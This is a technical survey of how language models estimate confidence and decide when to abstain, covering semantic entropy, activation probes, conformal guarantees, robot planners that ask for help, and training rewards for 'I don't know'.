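A model that has learned an answer should give the same one each time. Self-consistency, the basic version of this idea, samples several answers and uses the share that agree with the most common one as the confidence. When the answers are free text, a program must first determine which ones agree.

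Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes that judgement, and the system then calculates the entropy over the groups instead of over the strings. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with six answers that mean Canberra, three that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne. Counting the answers in each group gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

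−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits.

If all ten sampled answers meant Canberra but each was worded differently, the semantic entropy would be 0, while the entropy over the strings would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. If token probabilities are available, the system can use them to weight the groups instead of counting the answers in each group.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The models were from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller now. The method can also group answers incorrectly.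 When a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", the method counted two meanings and indicated uncertainty where there was none.

The method can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. If a model has learned from bad data that Australia's capital is Sydney, all ten samples will name Sydney and the entropy will be 0, as it would be if the model were right. Taking more samples doesn't help, because sampling shows only how much the answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

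The opposite failure comes from ambiguous questions. A model that has learned about both singers may answer a question about the female singer on Gimme Shelter with Merry Clayton five times and Lisa Fischer five times. Its semantic entropy is then 1 bit, though it isn't missing any facts about either singer. Semantic entropy measures the spread of the model's answers to the question as worded, so *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which more knowledge wouldn't reduce. An assistant can't tell from a high value whether to look up a fact or ask what the user meant. A low value doesn't rule out ambiguity either, since Goloburda and colleagues found that models often choose one interpretation and repeat the same answer.

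This takes considerable computation, because every question needs several full answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the extra answers help on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It tested how well each signal predicted whether the model would solve a problem at least once in five attempts.

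| Signal | Answers generated first | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained signal from the question alone | 0 | 0.57 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 1 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.75 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.78 |
| Trained self-assessment | 0 | 0.80 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the solvable and the unsolvable problems. Sampling five answers was barely better than sampling one. The trained self-assessment, in which the model reads the problem and decides whether to attempt it or hand it over, used about 151 tokens per problem. Its small lead over the other signals in the table is less impressive than it looks, because it was the only one trained on this target. For short factual answers, agreement among samples gives a good ranking. How the model was trained mostly determines whether the share of agreeing samples is also a usable probability.

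### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibration and why post-training tends to disturb it.

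A pretrained model might give answers with the same meaning in 70% of its samples for each question in a set, even though that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. It would then predict text better if it shifted some probability away from that meaning. Pretraining should produce this easy improvement, provided the model can tell before it starts writing how likely its answer is to have each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument and tested the rest on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step, since a model can't easily predict what answer its reasoning will lead to. Post-trained models weren't reliably calibrated either.

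Rewarding a model for right answers can make its samples agree more often than they are right. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to one answer and 0.4 to another, and earns a reward of 1 when it is right. Its expected reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if it samples in proportion to these probabilities, and 0.6 if it always gives the first answer. Training therefore favours always giving the first answer. Ten samples then have an agreement of 1.0 on questions where the model is right 60% of the time.

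Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't undo. For instance, if a model's samples never vary, rescaling their agreement can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

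### Probes on activations

A model may still contain information about its confidence even when its output no longer shows it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that a pretrained model already contains a confidence signal, and that training mostly improves how the model expresses that signal as stated confidence. A probe is a small classifier that estimates confidence directly from the model's activations. To train one, the developer records the activations on questions with known answers, marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict the mark.

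In the ACUTE protocol, Subramani and colleagues average a layer's activations over all the tokens of an answer and give the result to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They compare this method with raw and rescaled token probabilities. Their calibration error is a variant of ECE that doesn't need bins. Their utility score averages the quality of the resulting decisions over every possible threshold, and a perfect selector scores 1. If a model is right half the time, always reporting a confidence of 0.5 already scores 0.75. The table gives calibration error followed by utility, averaged over six open models.

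| Signal | MMLU | Tool calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.17 / 0.72 | 0.22 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.66 |
| Rescaled token probability | 0.07 / 0.79 | 0.02 / 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.77 |
| Probe on the best late layer | 0.07 / 0.83 | 0.07 / 0.87 | 0.08 / 0.77 |

Calibration error alone is misleading, as the results on tool calls show. Rescaling gave the lowest error there, but largely by moving every confidence towards the average accuracy. The probe had a higher error but led to better decisions. On summaries, the probe did no better than rescaling. A summary counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with that of a reference, which may have little to do with anything the model represents internally.

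Probes add little computing time. For a larger model, generating a tool call took almost 16 seconds, while running the probe's classifier took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Probes also need few training examples. On tool calls, with one of the models, probes trained on 25 marked answers did better than rescaling fitted on 1,000. However, probes require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model rarely have.

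Measuring confidence from a model's activations seems to be harder before the model has answered. Yang and colleagues trained a probe on the question alone, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 on mathematics for Qwen3-4B. The model itself, when trained to make the assessment, reached 0.85, averaged over three runs. On questions like those in its training set, a probe that reads the finished answer can both rank answers by confidence and estimate the probability that each is correct.

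### New subjects and datasets

Users ask about things that the developer's marked examples don't cover. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tests this case with a small language model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, and half came from a different one, such as a dataset based on news articles. When the model's own probabilities were used as its confidence, the system could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. It could have answered 75% at that accuracy if every correct answer had ranked above every wrong one in confidence.

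The cause was uneven overconfidence, as with the two readings of "old". The model was more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, so it ranked its answers to the unfamiliar ones too high.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to predict errors from the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Trained only on familiar questions, the classifier raised coverage to 54%. Adding questions from a third dataset, different from both halves of the test, raised coverage to 56%. Training on some unfamiliar questions helped with other unfamiliar questions, but most of the gap to the perfect ranking remained.

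Calibration often worsens more than ranking when the subject changes. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. A model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. On a story-completion task, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its AUROC was 0.606 and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5.

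Yang and colleagues report similarly mixed transfer. Models trained to assess themselves on science did almost as well on mathematics as those trained on mathematics. Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics had a macro-F1 of 0.51 on science, compared with 0.64 when trained on science. Neither training set included programming problems, but the same model's best score on them after training was 0.63, up from 0.41 without training.

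Such predictors might only have learned which questions are hard for any model. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing each predictor's decisions with the success rates of its own model and of an unrelated one. The decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the predictor's own model's success rate when the unrelated model's rate was held constant. Their correlation with the unrelated model's success rate was 0.04 to 0.09 when the own model's rate was held constant. So the predictors picked up something specific to their own model, although the effect is modest.

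Semantic entropy is computed without answers marked right or wrong, so it has no training set that new questions could differ from. Farquhar and colleagues found that the classifier trained on activations did worse when its training questions came from different datasets than the test questions. But converting semantic entropy into a probability, or choosing a cut-off for it, still requires marked answers, which also come from a particular dataset.

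### Long answers and many steps

A biography can be right about a person's job and wrong about their birthplace, and a single confidence score for the whole text doesn't show which claim is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of the answers, averaged over the questions. Overall, this method identified false claims better than P(True) did, but it required many extra calls to the model. The method suits text whose claims can be checked separately.

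The steps of an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, can't be treated separately. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers three ways to summarize confidence over a whole run: take the last step's confidence, the lowest, or the average. If an agent takes twenty steps with a confidence of 0.95 in each, all three methods give 0.95. But if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. That figure may be too low, because an agent can notice a mistake and undo it, and errors in related steps tend to occur together.

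More recent methods try to predict the outcome of the run directly. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the token probabilities from every step, whereas earlier methods usually used only those from the final action. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state at each step its chance of eventually reaching the goal, and reports that this gives a reliable early signal across several environments. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), however, found that such forecasts became overconfident late in the run on more than one task, and that the choice of evaluation method could change a study's conclusions. Developers cannot yet rely on these probabilities for long runs without testing them on the same kind of task.

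An agent deciding whether to take a particular step needs its confidence in that step, which can differ from even a perfect forecast of the task's outcome. Suppose the agent has to delete the January backup at step 5 of 20. A confidence calculated at step 20 comes too late to stop the deletion. A forecast made at step 5 might be 0.4 because the later steps are difficult, even though the agent is almost certain that January is the right backup. It might also be 0.9 because the user would probably not notice a wrong deletion before the task ended. The forecast is still useful for deciding whether to hand over the whole task.

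## Setting the threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The threshold λ/(1 + λ) only works if the model's confidence is calibrated, and often it isn't. A developer can instead find a threshold using a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers that weren't used to train the model. The developer runs the model on these questions, checks which answers are wrong, and picks a threshold that should keep errors on new questions within a stated limit. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but the model has to abstain more often if the score ranks answers badly.

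### Limiting errors among the given answers

A threshold can produce few errors on the calibration questions by luck. A model with a true error rate of 5% has an 8% chance of getting 50 questions in a row right. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) accounts for this by bounding the true selective risk, which is the error rate among answered inputs. Suppose n calibration answers pass a threshold and k of them are wrong. The method finds the error rate b at which a model would make k or fewer errors in n answers with only a small probability δ. The true selective risk then exceeds b with a probability of at most δ. If k is 0, b solves (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. With δ = 0.05, it takes 29 answers, all correct, to show that the error rate is below 10%.

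To find the threshold, the method sorts the answers by confidence and tries the middle value. If b is within the limit, it tries a lower threshold, which would let the model answer more questions. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each try adds another chance of a misleading result, so the method divides δ by the number of tries, which is 13 for 5,000 examples.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, the classifier got about 6.5% of the images wrong when it answered them all. With an error limit of 1%, it answered 78.6% of them and got 0.9% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds, it answered 59.5% with a limit of 10% and only 21.3% with a limit of 2%.

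The search assumes that a higher threshold means a lower error rate, which isn't always true. Among the ten invented answers in the risk-coverage table, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 raises the selective risk from 20% to 25%. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that the search may therefore miss its target. They are correct, but the developer can see when this happens because the method also reports the bound b for its final threshold, and b holds even when it is above the target.

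### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a developer has 99 calibration questions with listed options and wants the set to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. For each question, the developer computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. The cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. (If the result isn't a whole number, it is rounded up.) For a new question, the developer scores each option the same way, and the set contains every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.75, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.25.

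The right answer to the new question also has a score, which is still unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, that score is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred scores. It is no higher than the cut if it ranks among the lowest 90, so the set contains the right answer with a probability of 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

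The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. With 99 examples, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky developer might get 85%.

### Conformal abstention for language models

Free text makes the right answer's score hard to calculate, because there are many ways to word the same answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the problem by counting errors instead. In their main experiments, Google's Gemini Pro answers a question, samples ten more answers and estimates how many of them match the first. That estimate is its confidence. An error counts only if the model answers and is wrong. With n calibration questions and a limit α, they choose the lowest threshold at which

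(errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 counts the new question as a wrong answer. With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, the model may answer at most nine of them wrongly. With a limit of 5% and fewer than 19 questions, no threshold qualifies and the model has to abstain on everything. Raising the threshold can only withdraw answers, so it never increases the number of errors, and the objection to Geifman and El-Yaniv's search doesn't apply.

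However, this guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the questions the model answers. The first share equals the second multiplied by the coverage. If the limit is 5% and the model answers only 20% of all questions, up to a quarter of its answers may be wrong.

The table shows how far apart the two can be. It uses the largest calibration sets that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried, with 800 questions for TriviaQA and 3,200 for Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have been somewhere. The last column is the third divided by the fourth.

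| Questions and limit | Confidence score | Given and wrong, of all questions | Coverage | Wrong, of given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Agreement | 8.2% | 88.3% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Agreement | 3.5% | 66.9% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Token probability | 3.8% | 38.6% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Agreement | 14.2% | 88.5% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Agreement | 7.1% | 34.7% | 20% |

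On TriviaQA, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% halved wrong answers as a share of all questions, but only because the model abstained on most of the questions it had answered before. The error rate among the remaining answers rose from 16% to 20%. The test had only about 200 questions, so the rise may be due to chance, but a user who received an answer had no more reason to trust it than before. On Temporal Sequences, where the answers are often long, both agreement and token probability kept errors within the 5% limit, and the model answered far more questions with agreement.

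The guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers are marked. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the model compare its own Temporal Sequences answers with the correct ones. After checking 100 of these comparisons by hand, they estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that it is more useful to control the error rate among given answers, since a user can see whether the model has answered. They first choose a threshold that fixes the coverage, then apply Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, answers half the questions, and three quarters of its right answers pass the threshold. Then 0.6 × 0.75/0.5 = 90% of the answers it gives are right. Their proof treats the accuracy measured on the calibration set as exact.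 With 100 questions, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so this bound is less secure than Geifman and El-Yaniv's. In their experiments on six datasets, the given answers were right 75% of the time on average.

### Guarantees within groups of questions

A model can meet a limit on average risk and still have a high error rate on hard questions, as with the easy and hard deletion requests. It can also exceed the limit when the mix of questions changes. For example, a model that answers every question and gets 5% of easy ones and 30% of hard ones wrong has an overall error rate of 10% when a fifth of the questions are hard, but 17.5% when half are.

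In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) give each group of questions its own threshold. They divided the ARC-Challenge questions into easy, medium and hard thirds, and aimed for a selective risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence. The system tries the threshold for the question's own group first. If the answer fails that threshold, the system tries a broader one, calibrated on the questions that the group thresholds left unanswered. It divides δ among all the thresholds so that every risk limit should hold at once.

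| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Selective risk, one threshold | Selective risk, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Qwen lost 37 points of coverage, although Salem and colleagues call the loss of coverage modest. Its error rate was also far below the 10% allowed, so the method was probably much more cautious than necessary. Without dividing δ, Qwen answered 58.4% of the questions, and its error rate still stayed within the limit in all 500 random splits of the data.

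With the single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of those splits, although the guarantee allowed this in only 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration sets, of about 586 questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bound is meant to hold for small samples. They tried 100 thresholds and kept the most permissive one that passed, but unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv, they didn't reduce δ to account for the number of thresholds tried. The test sets were also small, so a model with a true error rate just under 10% would sometimes have a measured rate above 10%.

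The case for group thresholds is stronger when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard and only 17% were easy. The single threshold exceeded the overall error limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, while separate thresholds never did. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which makes the test partly circular. When they used a different model's confidence instead, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama, and separate thresholds did so in 2%.

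### Asking when more than one action remains

A system can also use a conformal set to decide when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses one in KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in everyday language. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the robot should ask which bowl to use.

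In KnowNo, a language model (Google's PaLM-2L in most of the experiments) writes four possible next actions for a robot, labelled A to D, and the system adds E for "an option not listed here". The model gives each letter a probability, which avoids penalizing actions that take more words to describe. KnowNo keeps the options that pass a threshold set by conformal prediction on 400 calibration scenarios. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. As long as the person chooses correctly, the plan fails only when the right action is missing from the set, and the conformal guarantee limits how often that happens. Ren and colleagues also make the threshold more conservative, so that the limit holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

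"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their total reaches a chosen level. It tunes that level so that both methods have the same planning success rate in simulation, then tests both on real robots.

| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
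| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions, but it still asked many. When sorting food, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. It completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not whether the robot carries it out.

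With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time on the kitchen tasks, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. The model's unreliable confidence scores led to more questions rather than more errors. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends conformal planning from one robot to several.

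KnowNo controls the error rate without considering what a question is worth. Suppose an assistant applies the cut of 0.75 to the two backups. At probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both stay in the set and it asks. Once the file log raises January's probability to 0.875, only January remains and the assistant deletes it. Deleting has an expected utility of 0.375, while asking would have had 0.9. The assistant would also ask about two worthless files at 0.7 and 0.3, where a mistake would do no harm. A developer can set a stricter limit for dangerous tasks, but under any one limit the robot applies the same cut whether a mistake would start a fire or put a cup on the wrong shelf.

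### Giving a vaguer answer

A model can also reduce its errors by giving less specific answers. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) gives the example of a model that isn't sure which US city is the largest and answers that it is a coastal city.

The method samples 100 answers from a small Llama model and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones step by step to form larger sets. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it would add 2019 before 2016. GPT-4o then writes a claim to cover each set. The method uses a calibration set to determine what share of the sampled answers a claim must cover to keep the error rate within the limit. Asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. A vaguer answer, that the city was in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong, but the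 answer "Ukraine" was right.

On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, the small model's vaguer answers were right more often than GPT-4o's ordinary answers, which scored 38.2%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a vague answer counted as right if it was consistent with the correct one. Jiang and colleagues also found that the more accurate the answers became, the less informative they were. Naming only the country Litman came from is enough for someone who wants to know the country, but not for someone who has to enter a birthplace on a form. Actions often have no vaguer version, since the assistant can't, for example, delete "one of this year's backups" without choosing one.

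### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Conformal guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. If the new case tends to be harder than the others, its score is no longer equally likely to have any rank, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

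Even a new prompt can break the guarantee. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B, then switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the old threshold, 20.3% of the answers the model gave were wrong, twice the limit. Recalibrating on the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

A threshold calibrated on harder questions can also be too strict. One calibrated on MMLU-Pro let Llama answer only 28.8% of ARC-Challenge, while one calibrated on 500 ARC questions let it answer 70.4%. With only 25 ARC questions for calibration, Llama couldn't answer anything, because this error limit requires at least 29.

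A further problem with agents is that each action changes what they see next, so the steps within a run aren't exchangeable. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole runs. The score for a run depends on the lowest probability that the model gave to the right action at any step. If that probability passes the cut, the right action passes at every step, so a robot can apply the same cut throughout without knowing what comes later. Each step in the calibration runs follows only right actions. The robot's own runs match this until it makes a mistake, and by then the run already counts as a failure.

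This solution allows far fewer errors at each step. If a run has 20 steps, errors are independent and at most 10% of runs may fail, the error rate per step can be only about 0.5%. New runs also have to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may stop being true as the assistant is used. After it has deleted all the obviously outdated backups, it will mostly face doubtful ones, and users may word their requests less carefully once they know that it will ask.

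*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a system that uses the feedback it receives to keep learning when to abstain. The method doesn't rely on exchangeability, and the feedback may be incomplete and even chosen by an adversary. The most that the system's risk can exceed the target shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so making this excess ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The guarantee allows errors while the system is learning, which may be acceptable for trivia questions but doesn't protect a user from an early mistake such as deleting their only backup.

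## Training a model to abstain

Conformal methods and other fitted thresholds filter a model's answers without changing the model. A developer can also train the model to abstain, or to report confidence scores reliable enough to filter on. The score given to "I don't know" in training and testing then strongly affects what the model learns.

### Why guessing wins

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With no penalty for errors (λ = 0), guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

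A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence training because developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and training methods. That is plausible, though they don't measure the size of the effect. An early experiment by Terven and colleagues tested the scoring incentive more directly by building it into the training reward. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B on trivia with a reward that treated errors and abstentions alike, and another with a reward that penalized errors. When they scored both versions with a penalty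 for errors, the first averaged −0.133 and the second 0.034.

### The errors that pretraining leaves

Kalai and colleagues also have a statistical argument about where the errors come from. It starts with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and false ones, given an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Any language model can do this sorting. If there are E possible false statements, count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods, because it either gives too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones. The result is

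error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the model with its training data: it is the difference between the total probabilities they give to the statements above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

When a birthday never appears in the training data, a model with no other information about it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is correct and 364 are wrong. Because 1/365 is just below the cut-off of 1/364, the model rejects every date, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the sorting test, so the sorting error is 0.5. No date passes the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's real error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

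The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how much is missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly this share. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times. But the error rate can be higher than this share. Models have often invented book and article references, even though these also tend to appear many times, and Kalai and colleagues explain those errors separately, by the model's poor way of representing such records.

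They also show that a model that makes no errors must have a large δ, and they therefore call it poorly calibrated. But the threshold rule needs a different kind of calibration, because δ concerns how often the model writes each statement. A model could abstain on every unfamiliar birthday and still have calibrated confidence in the answers it gives.

Another theory attributes overconfident errors to the pressure to store information in as little space as possible (Guo and Li, 2026, cited in *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026). If a model stores some falsehoods with the same confidence as facts, a penalty for errors may not help it tell the two apart.

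### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in a test's instructions. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. They want to add these instructions to the tests that developers already compete on, since separate tests for hallucination get little attention.

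If a test has a hidden penalty, a cautious model may win at one value and a bold one at another. If the model knows the penalty, it can adjust, and one model can be the best at every value. Nobody has to agree on what an error really costs, either. (OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without any numbers.)

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives average scores with and without this check.

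| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score when errors carry no penalty and raises it when they do, whether or not the question states the penalty. Most of the change in incentive therefore comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty mainly helped the models without the check, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Telling a model the penalty is evidently not enough to make it abstain when it should.

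Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold in tests and still guess when a user asks a question without one. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers or for questions that leave the user's intended meaning unstated. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model assumes mobile phones, which is the same problem as with the two backups.

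### Labels and three-valued rewards

The first training methods used labels. In R-Tuning (2023), developers identify which questions a model can answer, then fine-tune it to express uncertainty about the rest. The labels describe the model before training and fix its level of caution in advance. Liang and colleagues say that this kind of fine-tuning often produces stock refusals, and that rewording a question can change whether the model abstains.

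Later methods mostly use reinforcement learning. For each question, the model produces a group of responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) shows that a two-valued reward can fail to teach abstention because it scores abstentions and wrong answers the same, at −1. If a group consists of an abstention and a wrong answer, neither is above average, so training does not favor abstaining.

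TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is a penalty of λ = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 0.5. Training compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question. If the group has one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, the average is −0.25, so training encourages the abstention. If it has two right answers, one wrong one and an abstention, the average is +0.25, so training discourages the abstention.

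A threshold of 0.5 is too low for some uses. An assistant that learned this threshold perfectly would delete the January backup at 0.7 confidence, although the stakes are high enough to require 0.8. A developer could train with a larger penalty, but would have to retrain for each new penalty.

A larger penalty doesn't always change what the model learns. Terven and colleagues trained with the same scoring they used for testing, which subtracts t from the score of every answer, right or wrong. If every response in a group is an answer, raising t lowers all the rewards equally, so each response stays as far from the average as before. Raising t therefore can't teach a model to abstain if it never abstains during training.

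### Keeping the model from always abstaining

Training can also make a model abstain every time. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above c. The fallback could be abstaining, undoing changes to a database or passing the task to another model. They first trained a small network to solve mazes, with an easily reached safe square as the fallback. With standard methods, the network soon went to the safe square every time when c was 0.4, and almost never when c was 0.1. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics at c = 0.4, also learned to abstain on every training problem.

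Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal fades as one outcome takes over. A model that abstains 99.9% of the time rarely produces a success to learn from, so it can stay stuck even when trying would earn more. They replace the average reward with a different objective:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithms give rare successes more weight relative to abstentions. If a group contains one success, six abstentions and one error, and c is 0.4, the success gets a weight of 0.66 and each abstention gets 0.06. Under the original reward, these weights were 1 and 0.4.

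This objective doesn't follow the threshold rule exactly. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability s and that the model makes an attempt with probability a. Then P(success) = as and P(error) = a(1 − s). Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = (1 − c)/(1 − s).

When s is at least c, this is 1 or more, so the model should always try. When s is below c, the model should still try some of the time, whereas the threshold rule would have it always abstain. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.5, it should try in 40% of cases. Actual training may make the model more cautious, because a group with no successes only pushes it away from errors.

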